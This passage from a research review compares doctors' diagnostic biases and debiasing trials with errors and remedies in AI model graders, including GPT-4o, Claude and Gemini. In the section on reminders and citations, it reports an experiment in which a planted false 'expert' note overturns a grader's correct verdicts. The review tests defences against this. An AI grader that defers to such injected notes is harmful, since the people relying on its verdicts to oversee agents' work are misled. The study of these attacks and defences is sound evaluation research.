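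An experiment that Royce and colleagues describe provides a better argument. Senior physicians, residents and medical students each worked through four cases in which contradictory information appeared halfway. The three groups were equally accurate, even though they must have differed greatly in knowledge, and the more experienced physicians tended to keep their first impression. Four cases are very few, but if errors came only from a lack of knowledge, the more experienced physicians should have been clearly more accurate.

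Some researchers avoid the dispute by recording what the doctor failed to do. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* covers 347 patients in Swiss hospitals, of whom 52 had a diagnostic error. In 40 of the 52, the doctors had not considered the correct diagnosis, and in 31 they had not ordered the appropriate tests. Neither finding shows whether the cause was bias, ignorance or a busy ward.

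The dispute is easier to settle for an AI model, because researchers can rerun it on the same case with no memory of its first answer. When asked directly, the park-bench grader answered correctly that the photograph didn't give a name, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its verdict. GPT-4o's wrong replies to emotional speakers, by contrast, came more often from failing to recognise the emotion.

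*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) compared how well six models diagnosed cases when they had to gather the information and when they were given it. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 16% to 35% of cases when they had to interview a simulated patient and order tests, compared with 47% to 69% when they received all the information at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 35% to 69%. The models therefore knew enough to diagnose many of the cases they missed, though they may not have known what to ask. Chiu and colleagues attribute failures to anchoring and premature closure, but also to the opposite problem of ordering too many tests.

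### Answering when no option is right

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, use the clinical term "premature closure" for models that answer when they should hold back. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which comes from African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half the questions and instructed the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate.

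Five models still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time on MedQA and 53% to 82% on AfriMed-QA. A second version of the prompt added a requirement to abstain unless the model was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

Handler and colleagues also tested models on open-ended health questions: 861 ordinary questions from the HealthBench benchmark and 191 requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe advice. In these tests, premature closure meant giving confident or specific guidance when the model should have asked for more information, admitted uncertainty, urged the patient to seek care or refused. The table shows how often each model did this, in percent, without and then with a safety prompt.

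| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 | 78 → 53 | 81 → 65 |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 | 74 → 48 | 82 → 66 |
| HealthBench questions | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 | 45 → 38 | 25 → 19 |
| Provocative requests | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 | 91 → 82 | 59 → 51 |

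The safety prompt helped every model on every set, but the average on the two multiple-choice sets fell only from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it became less accurate on questions that did have a right answer. The other four models lost an average of one point on those questions.

The multiple-choice result is only loosely a case of premature closure. A doctor who closes prematurely could have gathered more information, but these models had the whole question and no way to get anything else. A simpler explanation is that exam questions almost always include the right answer. A model that relies on this pattern will pick the best remaining option when the right one is missing, much as a pairwise grader picks a winner when both answers are wrong. Relying on the pattern is sensible for ordinary exams, but it caused errors here because half the questions omitted the right answer.

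On the open-ended questions, the models responded better to signs of danger than to missing context. When a question lacked important details, they closed prematurely 5% to 36% of the time if it suggested a possible emergency and 73% to 96% of the time if it seemed harmless. The higher rate is partly due to the definition, which counted any direct answer to these seemingly harmless questions as an error unless the model sought clarification. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels in the main results, including those for its own answers, although Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it fairly well as a second judge (kappa 0.685).

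The results also suggest that the label covers more than one weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models on both multiple-choice sets and the best on the provocative requests. Without the safety prompt, the rank correlation between the five models' results on MedQA and on the provocative requests is −0.1. A single tendency to commit too early should have put the models in a similar order on both, though five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

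### Models that stop asking for tests

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, come closer to the clinical meaning because their models could request more information. They gave 32 models 20 invented but realistic blood cancer cases, each with three rounds that ran from the first outpatient visit to the final treatment plan. A model could ask for one piece of information at a time and decided when to commit to a diagnosis.

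The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. In each of the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the third they obtained 26%, and often didn't read genetic results that were critical for choosing a treatment. Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. That doesn't prove that requesting more would have raised a given model's score, since more capable models may both request more and reason better.

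Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 of the models and classify the mistakes using a list adapted from Croskerry's. They told it to judge each error by the information the model had at the time, a sensible guard against hindsight. One of the researchers checked 50 of the entries. The most common labels were search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring.

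The labels are sparse, though. Claude found 93 errors in 89 traces, which were 8.8% of all traces. Across all 32 models, more than half of the diagnoses in the first and last rounds were wrong or incomplete. If the 17 models were typical, the labels can account for at most about a sixth of the wrong or incomplete diagnoses. Claude left out incomplete work-ups and missed findings because other parts of the experiment already measured them. The paper also classifies the labels inconsistently. It defines search satisficing and premature closure as cognitive biases in its methods, but reports in its results that process errors outnumbered biases and that anchoring was the most frequent bias.

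Braitsch and colleagues also infer anchoring from how diagnoses changed between rounds. Of the 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 66% remained wrong or incomplete in the third. But the required answer became more specific each round. In one case, the models first diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and later correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia, but they lost marks because they didn't give the full genetic classification. Braitsch and colleagues count this as a deterioration, but models that replaced their first diagnosis with the right disease had hardly anchored on it. They may not have requested the genetic results, or may not have known how to classify them.

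Handler et al. and Braitsch et al. both tested models that were making diagnoses. A grader starts from finished work that already proposes an answer, so it is more like a doctor who receives a patient with a diagnosis attached. Errors from inheriting someone else's thinking may therefore be more relevant to graders than premature closure is, but neither experiment measured them.

### Why a shared label doesn't prove a shared cause

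The term "search satisficing" can mislead even within medicine. It implies that a radiologist who finds one abnormality is satisfied and stops searching, but eye tracking only partly supports this. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* describes an experiment in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Recognition errors became more frequent when an image contained more than one abnormality. Most of these radiologists had kept searching but failed to recognise what they saw. The newer name, "subsequent search misses", describes the result without assuming a cause.

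The risk is greater when the same name is used for a person's error and a model's. Amoei and colleagues point out that a clinician anchors by fixating on a first impression, while a model that appears to anchor is plausibly responding to the content and order of its prompt. In a trial they cite, a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. An observer could call that anchoring, diagnostic momentum or copying. GPT-4.1's reaction to earlier scores also doesn't always match the clinical pattern, since on one text a very low score and a near pass had almost the same effect.

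The causes may still be related in some cases. Models learn from text that people wrote, so a model could pick up doctors' habit of favouring the typical diagnosis along with the medical facts. It could also develop the habit because typical diagnoses are usually right. Either way, a remedy that interrupts a doctor's fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) may not work on a model, since these experiments don't show that models have a System 1.

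A shared label also doesn't mean that doctors and models fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure the overlap by comparing both on the same patients. In their worked example, clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. If both are wrong in 1.5%, they share about twice as many failures as chance would produce, regardless of how reviewers label them.

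## Trials of checklists and forced reconsideration with clinicians

If cognitive biases cause diagnostic errors, doctors who learn to watch for those biases should make fewer errors. Croskerry recommended this training for medical students. It teaches what medical educators call cognitive forcing strategies, in which the doctor identifies a bias that could be affecting the diagnosis and takes a deliberate step to counter it. Researchers have since tested this training and several other remedies, mostly on written or simulated cases.

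The remedies differ in what the doctor has to do. With general reminders, the doctor tries to recall common biases or simply thinks again. Diagnosis lists name diseases that could explain the patient's main symptom. In structured reflection, the doctor writes out the findings for and against each diagnosis. In re-examination, the doctor goes back to the patient or the test result. A list can include a disease the doctor hadn't thought of, and a second examination can reveal a new fact about the patient. Reminders and reflection provide no new information, so they can help only doctors who already have the information needed for the right diagnosis or who respond by looking for it.

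### Reminders about bias

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a reminder called SLOW, which is meant to make doctors slow down. The letters stand for Sure, Look (or Lacking, or Link), Opposite and Worst case. Medical professionals from the UK, Ireland and North America worked through ten short cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. The group given the reminder had to complete a SLOW checklist after each case before going on.

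The SLOW group solved 2.8 of the ten cases on average and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 cases fewer to 0.45 cases more. The SLOW group took only about 11 seconds longer per case, a difference that chance could explain, and the researchers wondered whether some participants had clicked through the reminder prompts.

About 300 people started the trial, but only 76 gave usable answers, less than half the 168 the researchers had planned for. Even so, the interval excludes a gain of half a case in ten. The dropouts are a bigger worry than the sample size, because the people who persisted with the checklist may differ from those who persisted without it. Some cases were also too hard to show a difference between the groups, such as the one about base rates, which only one participant solved.

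O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors to think aloud over the cases, most of them using the tool. These participants liked it, and the researchers judged that their plans for the patients became safer. Given the trial's result, people liking a reminder is poor evidence that it improves accuracy. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* presents a similar tool, which experts rated highly, but its developers didn't test whether it made doctors more accurate.

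Training students in advance has done no better. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, taught 145 senior medical students about search satisficing and availability bias in a 90-minute seminar. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead. About three weeks later, both groups took an exam that included six cases related to the training.

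Two of the cases had a second diagnosis, such as a dislocated finger in a patient with a broken bone in the hand, and 52% of the trained students looked for it, compared with 48% of the untrained students. In two more cases, the right diagnosis was an uncommon condition that could be mistaken for a common one, and 45% of each group identified it. The last two cases had no second diagnosis, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained students reported one anyway. Many of these students may have had trouble reading the X-rays and heart tracings, which a warning about bias can't fix.

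The trial wasn't randomised. The first eight groups of students to come through the emergency department received the training, and the next three served as controls. The trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 20 percentage points, so the researchers could easily have missed a gain of 5 points.

In *"Consider-the-Opposite" Debiasing to Improve Self-Assessment Accuracy in Anesthesiology Trainees* (2025), trainees rated their own skills before and after an exercise in considering the opposite. The accuracy of their ratings hardly changed for technical skills but improved by 5.6% for communication and leadership, which was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful improvement.

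In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), Norman, Monteiro and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Their review isn't fully independent of the seminar trial, because Norman and Sherbino worked on both. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reaches a similar conclusion. It describes an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which learning the features that distinguish similar-looking diseases protected physicians against bias.

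### Lists of possible diagnoses

A diagnosis list is one way to supply such knowledge during the case. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students watched a short video of each patient, ordered as many of the 30 available tests as they liked, and gave a diagnosis.

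The researchers randomly assigned the students to groups. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students had the same task as the second group but also received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for three of the six patients. The researchers warned them that the list might be incomplete.

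| Condition | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Final diagnosis right | Time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | not recorded | 49% | 2:59 | 59 |
| Write down alternatives | 69% | 53% | 3:28 | 65 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 3:52 | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 4:20 | 68 |

After the researchers adjusted for case difficulty, a list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 points over the control group (95% interval 11 to 34). A list without it lowered accuracy by 3 points, but this result was compatible with no effect (interval −15 to 9). Writing down alternatives added 4 points, which was also compatible with no effect.

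Students who wrote down alternatives without a list included the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in 53%, so in at least 16% of cases they thought of the right diagnosis and rejected it. All the groups ordered between 22 and 24 tests on average, so the lists didn't lead students to look for more evidence. The lists' benefit must have come from how students interpreted the results or from recognising a disease they couldn't recall unaided.

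Whether a list is worth using depends on how often it contains the right diagnosis. If it does so in a share $p$ of cases, the observed averages imply an accuracy of

$$0.75p + 0.43(1-p).$$

This exceeds the control group's 0.49 when $p$ is above about 19%, and the 0.53 from writing down alternatives when $p$ is above about 31%. A list of common causes would easily meet both conditions in most emergency departments. Any harm would fall on patients whose disease isn't on the list. They tend to have rare diseases that doctors already miss.

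The lists also raised students' confidence by about 10 points, whether or not the right diagnosis was listed. Confidence may also have become a less reliable sign of a correct answer. Students in the control group were 11 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, compared with 3 points for students whose list included the right diagnosis, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

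Researchers disagree about which cases benefit. Kämmer and colleagues found that the lists were useful for more than just difficult patients. They report that in an earlier experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, a list helped only with difficult cases. According to a review of checklists by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), that experiment also included a general checklist about bias, which didn't substantially reduce errors. AHRQ adds that checklists seem to help novices more than experts, and to help more with complex cases than simple ones, but that doctors often can't tell in advance which cases are complex.

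*Diagnostic Errors* reports an experiment in which surgical trainees who used diagnosis lists made about as many errors as those who didn't (p = 0.56).

### Findings for and against

Structured reflection makes the doctor work through the details of the case. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes a procedure that Mamede and colleagues published in 2008. The doctor rereads the case, writes down the first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that oppose it, and the findings that would be expected with that disease but are missing. The doctor then names alternative diagnoses, makes the same three lists for each, and ranks all the diagnoses.

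A doctor who suspects a skin infection in a patient with a painful red leg, and checks only that diagnosis, may pass over the patient's recent surgery and immobility because neither contradicts an infection. They become important once the doctor makes a separate list for a blood clot. A doctor given only a general reminder has to notice their importance unaided.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* tested forced reconsideration on 61 sixth-year students at a Brazilian medical school. All made initial diagnoses for the same 12 skin cases. One group then reflected on each case in a structured way, while the other did an unrelated task to fill the time. The reflection group got 49.7% of the final diagnoses right and the control group 38.4% (p = 0.002), a difference of about 1.4 cases out of 12. Confidence didn't change significantly.

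That effect is large, about 0.84 standard deviations. But the control group spent the extra time on something else, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the procedure and how much from thinking about the case for longer. The experiment with surgical trainees is only a weak test of whether extra time alone helps. Trainees given 30 minutes did no better than those given 15 (p = 0.74), but they used just 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 in the 15-minute group.

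Other results for reflection are less impressive. Kämmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) in which guided reflection had no effect on medical students' accuracy. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (2019) covers 44 studies and reports an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations for reflection. With an effect of that size, the average person who reflected would do better than about 65% of those who didn't.

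### Examining the patient again

None of these procedures can recover a sign that the doctor never noticed. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (2013), Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues had internal medicine residents examine a simulator that reproduces the signs of heart disease. The residents then reviewed their diagnoses with a checklist of the main parts of a heart examination.

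The checklist helped only when the residents could examine the simulator again. Under that condition, clinicians found and fixed up to 10% of their diagnostic errors, according to a later summary, *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015). Going through the same checklist from memory wasn't enough. The information limit would predict this if the residents had missed or misheard a heart sound the first time, because their memory would contain the same mistake.

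In a second experiment in the 2015 paper, 16 cardiology residents interpreted 12 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They made an average of 1.5 errors per ECG before checking their work. They were told to check every interpretation, and for half the ECGs they were also told to identify six features: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia and intervals.

| | General prompt | Checklist of features |
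|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected per ECG | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Time spent checking | 21 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Points where the eyes rested | 52 | 88 |
| Share of the 12 leads looked at | 55% | 65% |

The residents could look at the ECG again in both conditions, but this alone led them to correct almost no errors. They did correct errors when the checklist also told them what to look for, and eye tracking shows that they then looked more thoroughly. The figures for corrected errors are net of any new errors introduced during checking.

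The study had only 16 residents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the extra 11 seconds may account for some of it. Sibbald and colleagues suggest testing this by giving both groups the same time. They also point out that this kind of checklist suits tasks with a known set of important features. It would be hard to write one for a patient who complains of tiredness.

Hospitals have also tried repeat examinations on real patients. Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, reviewed 26 studies from clinical settings, nine of them randomised. In one of the non-randomised studies, a US trauma team treated 3,265 injured children. A surgeon re-examined each admitted child daily, starting within 24 hours of the first assessment, and delayed diagnoses became less common. The hospital had also given each member of the team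 a fixed role, so the repeat examinations may not explain all of the improvement. Some injuries also become easier to detect after a day, so a later examination can provide new evidence as well as a second look.

### From test cases to real patients

Most of these experiments used cases that participants often got wrong. That makes an improvement easier to detect, but it also hides the cost of reconsidering a correct diagnosis. Let $e$ be the share of first diagnoses that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong diagnoses that a remedy corrects, and $d$ the share of right diagnoses that it turns wrong. The net change in accuracy is

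$$eh - (1-e)d.$$

Suppose a remedy corrects 20% of wrong diagnoses and makes 5% of right ones wrong. If 70% of first diagnoses are wrong, as in the SLOW trial, accuracy rises by 12.5 points. If 10% are wrong, which is within the usual estimates of 5% to 15% for a clinic, accuracy falls by 2.5 points. Accuracy stays the same if 20% are wrong. Most of the trials report only the overall accuracy or the net number of corrections, so readers can't work out how the remedy would perform on easier cases.

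Few trials have tested checklists with real patients. In one Iowa trial, seven physicians read a list of possible diagnoses aloud after examining each patient, and seven others worked as usual. A month later, researchers used medical records and phone calls to check the original diagnoses of 90 of the 100 patients. They couldn't reach the other 10 and counted their diagnoses as correct. Eight of those 10 had seen physicians without the list. The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with the list and 17.8% for the others (p = 0.46). With so few physicians and only 17 errors, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

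Reading the list led physicians to correct one wrong diagnosis among 53 patients and didn't turn any right diagnosis wrong. That correction accounts for about 2 points of the 6.6-point gap. The rest may be due to chance, or to physicians being more careful because they knew they would have to read the list. Reading it took 80 seconds on average.

The extra time matters more in an emergency department than in an experiment. In Kämmer and colleagues' study, students given a list without the right diagnosis took 81 seconds longer per patient, an increase of almost half, with no measurable benefit. Checking an ECG with the six-feature checklist took only 32 seconds. Experienced doctors would probably gain less from checklists because they make fewer errors. Earlier experiments by Sibbald and colleagues found that checklists fixed a similar proportion of errors at every level of expertise, but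 fewer errors in total among experts.

### General reminders and specific content

The most recent meta-analysis of such tools, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), covers 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. Excluding the three experiments in which people were first trained to use the tool, the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.29. At that effect size, the average person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. The researchers found no factor that predicted a larger benefit, so their analysis doesn't show that specific checklists work better than general reminders.

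It also doesn't show that the types of tool work equally well, because the experiments used different cases, participants and measures, which makes a difference between types hard to detect. Experiments that compare two remedies on the same cases are more informative, and in those, specific content worked better. Students with the right diagnosis on their list were 22 points more accurate than students who only had to write down alternatives. Cardiology residents corrected more errors with a list of features than with an instruction to check their work. General reminders might still have a small benefit that these trials were too small to detect.

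The case for letting doctors re-examine the evidence depends mainly on the heart simulator experiment, because the trauma teams changed several things at once. Together with the ECG results, the simulator experiment suggests that doctors need both a chance to look again and a specific idea of what to look for. The simulator and ECG experiments both tested heart diagnosis, where experts can list the important features in advance.

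## Trials of similar remedies on model graders

Remedies like these are easier to test on an AI grader than on a doctor, because researchers can rerun the same case with and without the remedy. They can also use software to enforce a procedure that a busy doctor might skip.

The remedies differ in how firmly they tie the verdict to the evidence. Some only remind the grader to rely on the evidence. Others make it write something before it decides, such as its own answer or a corrected version of the work. Others require it to cite the evidence. A separate program can then check that the cited evidence exists, or apply a rule to the evidence directly.

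### Reminders

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies against their false note from an expert, with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. One was a one-line reminder in the system prompt that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial, and that the grader should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.

The other three remedies required more work. One was a page of instructions that the researchers derived from the grader's past runs. It told the grader to rerun tests, check each requirement separately and distrust the agent's claims. Another, a citation requirement, made the grader list the task's requirements itself, cite something it had observed for each one, and pass the work only if every requirement had a citation. The third was a second review, carried out without tools, which reversed any fail that didn't cite a specific observed failure.

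| Remedy | Right verdicts turned wrong (harmful flips) | Wrong verdicts turned right (helpful flips) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Reminder | 5% | 12% |
| Learned instructions | 8% | 13% |
| Required citations | 16% | 19% |
| Second review | 16% | 29% |

The one-line reminder prevented the most harmful flips. Brown and colleagues point out that the remedies that worked best against false notes also blocked the most true ones, and that the loss of helpful flips was larger. It was larger in percentage points, but the reminder removed a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%), so the grader became slightly better at telling true notes from false ones. The learned instructions removed about 56% of both.

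The two-point reductions from required citations and the second review may be due to chance. Sonnet had 731 correct verdicts that a note could overturn in the main experiment, and with that many, a rate of 18% has a standard error of 1.4 points. The starting rates are also uncertain, because the same grader's rates in that experiment were 11% for harmful flips and 33% for helpful ones. The comparison between remedies is more reliable than the rates.

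Brown and colleagues treat the reminder's result as an optimistic bound because the people who wrote it knew what kind of note it had to resist. A reminder written for no particular threat would probably do worse. Brown and colleagues say the learned instructions' result is also an optimistic bound, although their appendix describes these instructions as written without knowledge of the attack. The instructions do include a warning that an expert's earlier review is not evidence, which describes the false note almost exactly.

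Reminders also can't help a grader that is unable to use the evidence. Miller and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4o to listen for a tone of voice that it often couldn't recognise.

### The net effect of a remedy

As with the clinical remedies, the net effect depends on how often the first verdict was right. Suppose a grader is right in a share $a$ of cases and always receives a note that contradicts its verdict. If the note turns a share $d$ of right verdicts wrong and a share $h$ of wrong verdicts right, accuracy changes by

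$$(1-a)h - ad.$$

Without any remedy, the note makes a grader that is right 80% of the time lose 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 points and gain 0.2 × 30 = 6.0, a net change of −8.4 points. With the reminder, the grader gains 2.4 points and loses 4.0, a net change of −1.6. With required citations, it gains 3.8 and loses 12.8, a net change of −9.0, which is slightly worse than with no remedy. The table gives the net change for other starting accuracies, assuming the flip rates stay the same.

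| Remedy | 50% right | 60% right | 70% right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6.0 | +1.2 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −13.2 |
| Reminder | +3.5 | +1.8 | +0.1 | −1.6 | −3.3 |
| Learned instructions | +2.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −5.9 |
| Required citations | +1.5 | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 | −12.5 |
| Second review | +6.5 | +2.0 | −2.5 | −7.0 | −11.5 |

Every note contradicts the grader, so an inaccurate grader receives many true notes, and a remedy that makes it ignore them does harm. The reminder is better than no remedy only if the grader is right more than 58% of the time. The threshold is 63% for the learned instructions and 85% for required citations.

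These figures depend heavily on the starting flip rates. With the rates of 11% and 33% from the main experiment, a grader that is right 80% of the time would lose only 2.2 points without any remedy.

Real reviewers don't contradict the grader every time. Suppose instead that a reviewer is right in a share $r$ of cases, that its mistakes are independent of the grader's, and that a note agreeing with the grader changes nothing. The change in accuracy is then

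$$(1-a)\,r\,h - a(1-r)\,d.$$

For a grader that is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time raises the grader's accuracy by 4.0 points without a remedy and by 1.8 with the reminder. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time lowers the grader's accuracy by 2.2 points without a remedy and by 0.2 with the reminder. The reminder therefore improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right less than about 74% of the time. A developer whose graders mostly see notes from competent experts would do better without it, but one who fears planted notes has reason to keep it.

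### Checklists

A checklist can tell the grader what counts as a defect or list many defects to look for. Kumar and colleagues had mixed results with these two uses. On 166 RAGTruth answers, they ran a grader with and without the source, the user's question and a statement of the task's requirements, in every combination. Stating the requirements removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer, more than either of the other inputs, but didn't help the grader find more errors. The source accounted for the entire gain of 32 percentage points in errors found. The researchers settled on this breakdown after a broader prediction had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

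A more exact question also reduced false alarms. On tasks with requirements that a program can check, Kumar and colleagues asked the grader whether a response satisfied every requirement instead of whether it was good. The grader then marked 40.5% of satisfied requirements as violated, down from 55.3%.

On the same kind of task, a list of 25 defect types raised the share of violations the grader found by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points, which would lower balanced accuracy by nearly 6 points. Each item on such a list probably gives the grader another reason to object.

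Another procedure had the grader restate the source before judging a summary of it. The grader's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, although an automatic check found most of the restatements faithful. Accuracy was even lower in a control version, in which the grader restated the grading instructions at the same length. Writing a long passage before judging may therefore account for some of the loss. Fox and colleagues had more success with a list of the facts in a medical transcript, perhaps because their grader then had to look for each fact in the note, whereas a restatement doesn't require any particular comparison.

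Extra steps can make a grader worse when it doesn't have the evidence. When Kumar and colleagues asked a grader to restate a source it hadn't seen, the share of errors it found fell from 83% to 65%. It may have made up a source that fitted the answer and then confirmed the answer against it. In another test, they gave a grader without the source a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer. An answer can misreport its source without contradicting itself, and the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%. False alarms also fell, from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer.

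### Answering the question first

The park-bench grader judged badly but could answer the question, so an obvious remedy is to have a grader answer first and then compare both candidates with its own answer. Zou and colleagues tried this and their own method, in which the grader corrects the candidates before comparing them. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent.

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer right | More informative answer wrong |
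|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Answer the question first | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| Correct the candidates first | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

Answering first made GPT-4o better at rejecting detailed answers that were wrong, but worse at accepting detailed answers that were right. Its own answer was usually too short to serve as a standard for both candidates. In one case, a candidate correctly described the position of a sign that GPT-4o's answer hadn't mentioned, and GPT-4o rejected the candidate for including it. Graders that compared news summaries with a reference summary seem to have made the same mistake.

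The loss in overall accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. If the more informative answer is wrong in a share $s$ of them, answering first changes GPT-4o's accuracy by

$$5.5s - 4.6(1-s)$$

points. This is −1.4 at the benchmark's 32%, zero at about 46% and +0.5 at an even split. Answering first could therefore help a developer whose models often invent details.

Other graders didn't all react as GPT-4o did. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, answering first lowered accuracy for five of the eight models and raised it for three, including both Gemini models. On VL-RewardBench, it raised accuracy for six of the eight. No change was larger than 3 points.

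### Correcting the candidates first

Zou and colleagues designed a three-step method, BIRCH, to produce a standard that is accurate but still as detailed as the candidates.

1. The grader checks each candidate against the picture. It corrects details that conflict with the picture and removes claims that the picture doesn't support, with an explanation. If a candidate calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 and the picture doesn't show enough to tell, the corrected version calls it a commercial airliner and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.
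2. It merges the corrected candidates into one reference text, which the researchers call an anchor.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and picks the better one.

In the park-bench case, the first step should remove the invented name and the claim about an inscription. The anchor would then include the fact that the name isn't visible, and the comparison would favour the candidate that declined to give one. If a candidate mentions the correct position of a sign, that detail stays in the anchor, so the grader has no reason to count it as an error.

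GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9.3 points overall. It rose by 19 points on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong and by 4.8 points on pairs where that answer was right. On a set with equal numbers of each kind, these figures imply a rise from 55.8% to 67.7%. All eight models improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points, and those with better vision generally gained more.

The improvement probably comes from using the candidates' claims to direct what the grader checks in the picture. Extra processing alone doesn't explain it, because answering first also adds a step. A grader that answers the question or writes a caption has no guide to which details will matter, and often leaves out the one on which the candidates differ. Reprocessing can help here without breaking the information limit, because the grader already had the picture and was using it poorly.

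The method still depends on how well the grader can correct mistakes. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score the correctness of the anchors and the original candidates. The candidates averaged 3.10 and 3.21, while anchors written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those written by the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. GPT-5 is itself an AI grader, but its scores are consistent with the larger accuracy gains for stronger models.

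Even with the anchor, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the more informative answer was wrong. Zou and colleagues found that a grader sometimes leaves a false claim uncorrected because the claim sounds informative. In other cases, the anchor is accurate and the grader still prefers the more detailed answer.

The first two steps take a single request, so the method adds one request to ordinary grading. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the average time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. Nearly doubling the time may be acceptable for a benchmark, but it adds considerable time in training, where a grader may score millions of answers.

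### Citing the evidence

A grader that has to cite evidence must first look for it. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required a citation for every complaint. False alarms fell 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. The numbering and the citation requirement were introduced together, so the numbering may explain some of the improvement.

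Brown and colleagues' citation requirement was much less effective. It hardly reduced harmful flips but blocked more than a third of the helpful ones. The graders in the two experiments made different mistakes. Kumar and colleagues' grader often criticized statements that the source supported, and searching for a citation could show that the criticism was baseless. Brown and colleagues' grader had usually found the right evidence already and then deferred to the expert.

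The database migration shows why requiring citations may not prevent this. The grader that failed the run wasn't required to cite evidence, but it listed its correct findings as evidence anyway, then added the expert's claim to the list. A citation requirement helps only if it defines what counts as evidence, and an expert's opinion about the work shouldn't count as an observation of the work.

The requirement was also one-sided, because the grader needed citations to pass the work but not to fail it. This may have left the grader open to false claims of failure and made it harder for it to accept true claims of success. The second review had the opposite bias because it examined only fails. It kept almost all the helpful flips but prevented few harmful ones, perhaps because graders can nearly always find some detail to cite. In one run, a grader confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files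 into new folders, then failed the work because some placements were "debatable".

### Checking that the evidence exists

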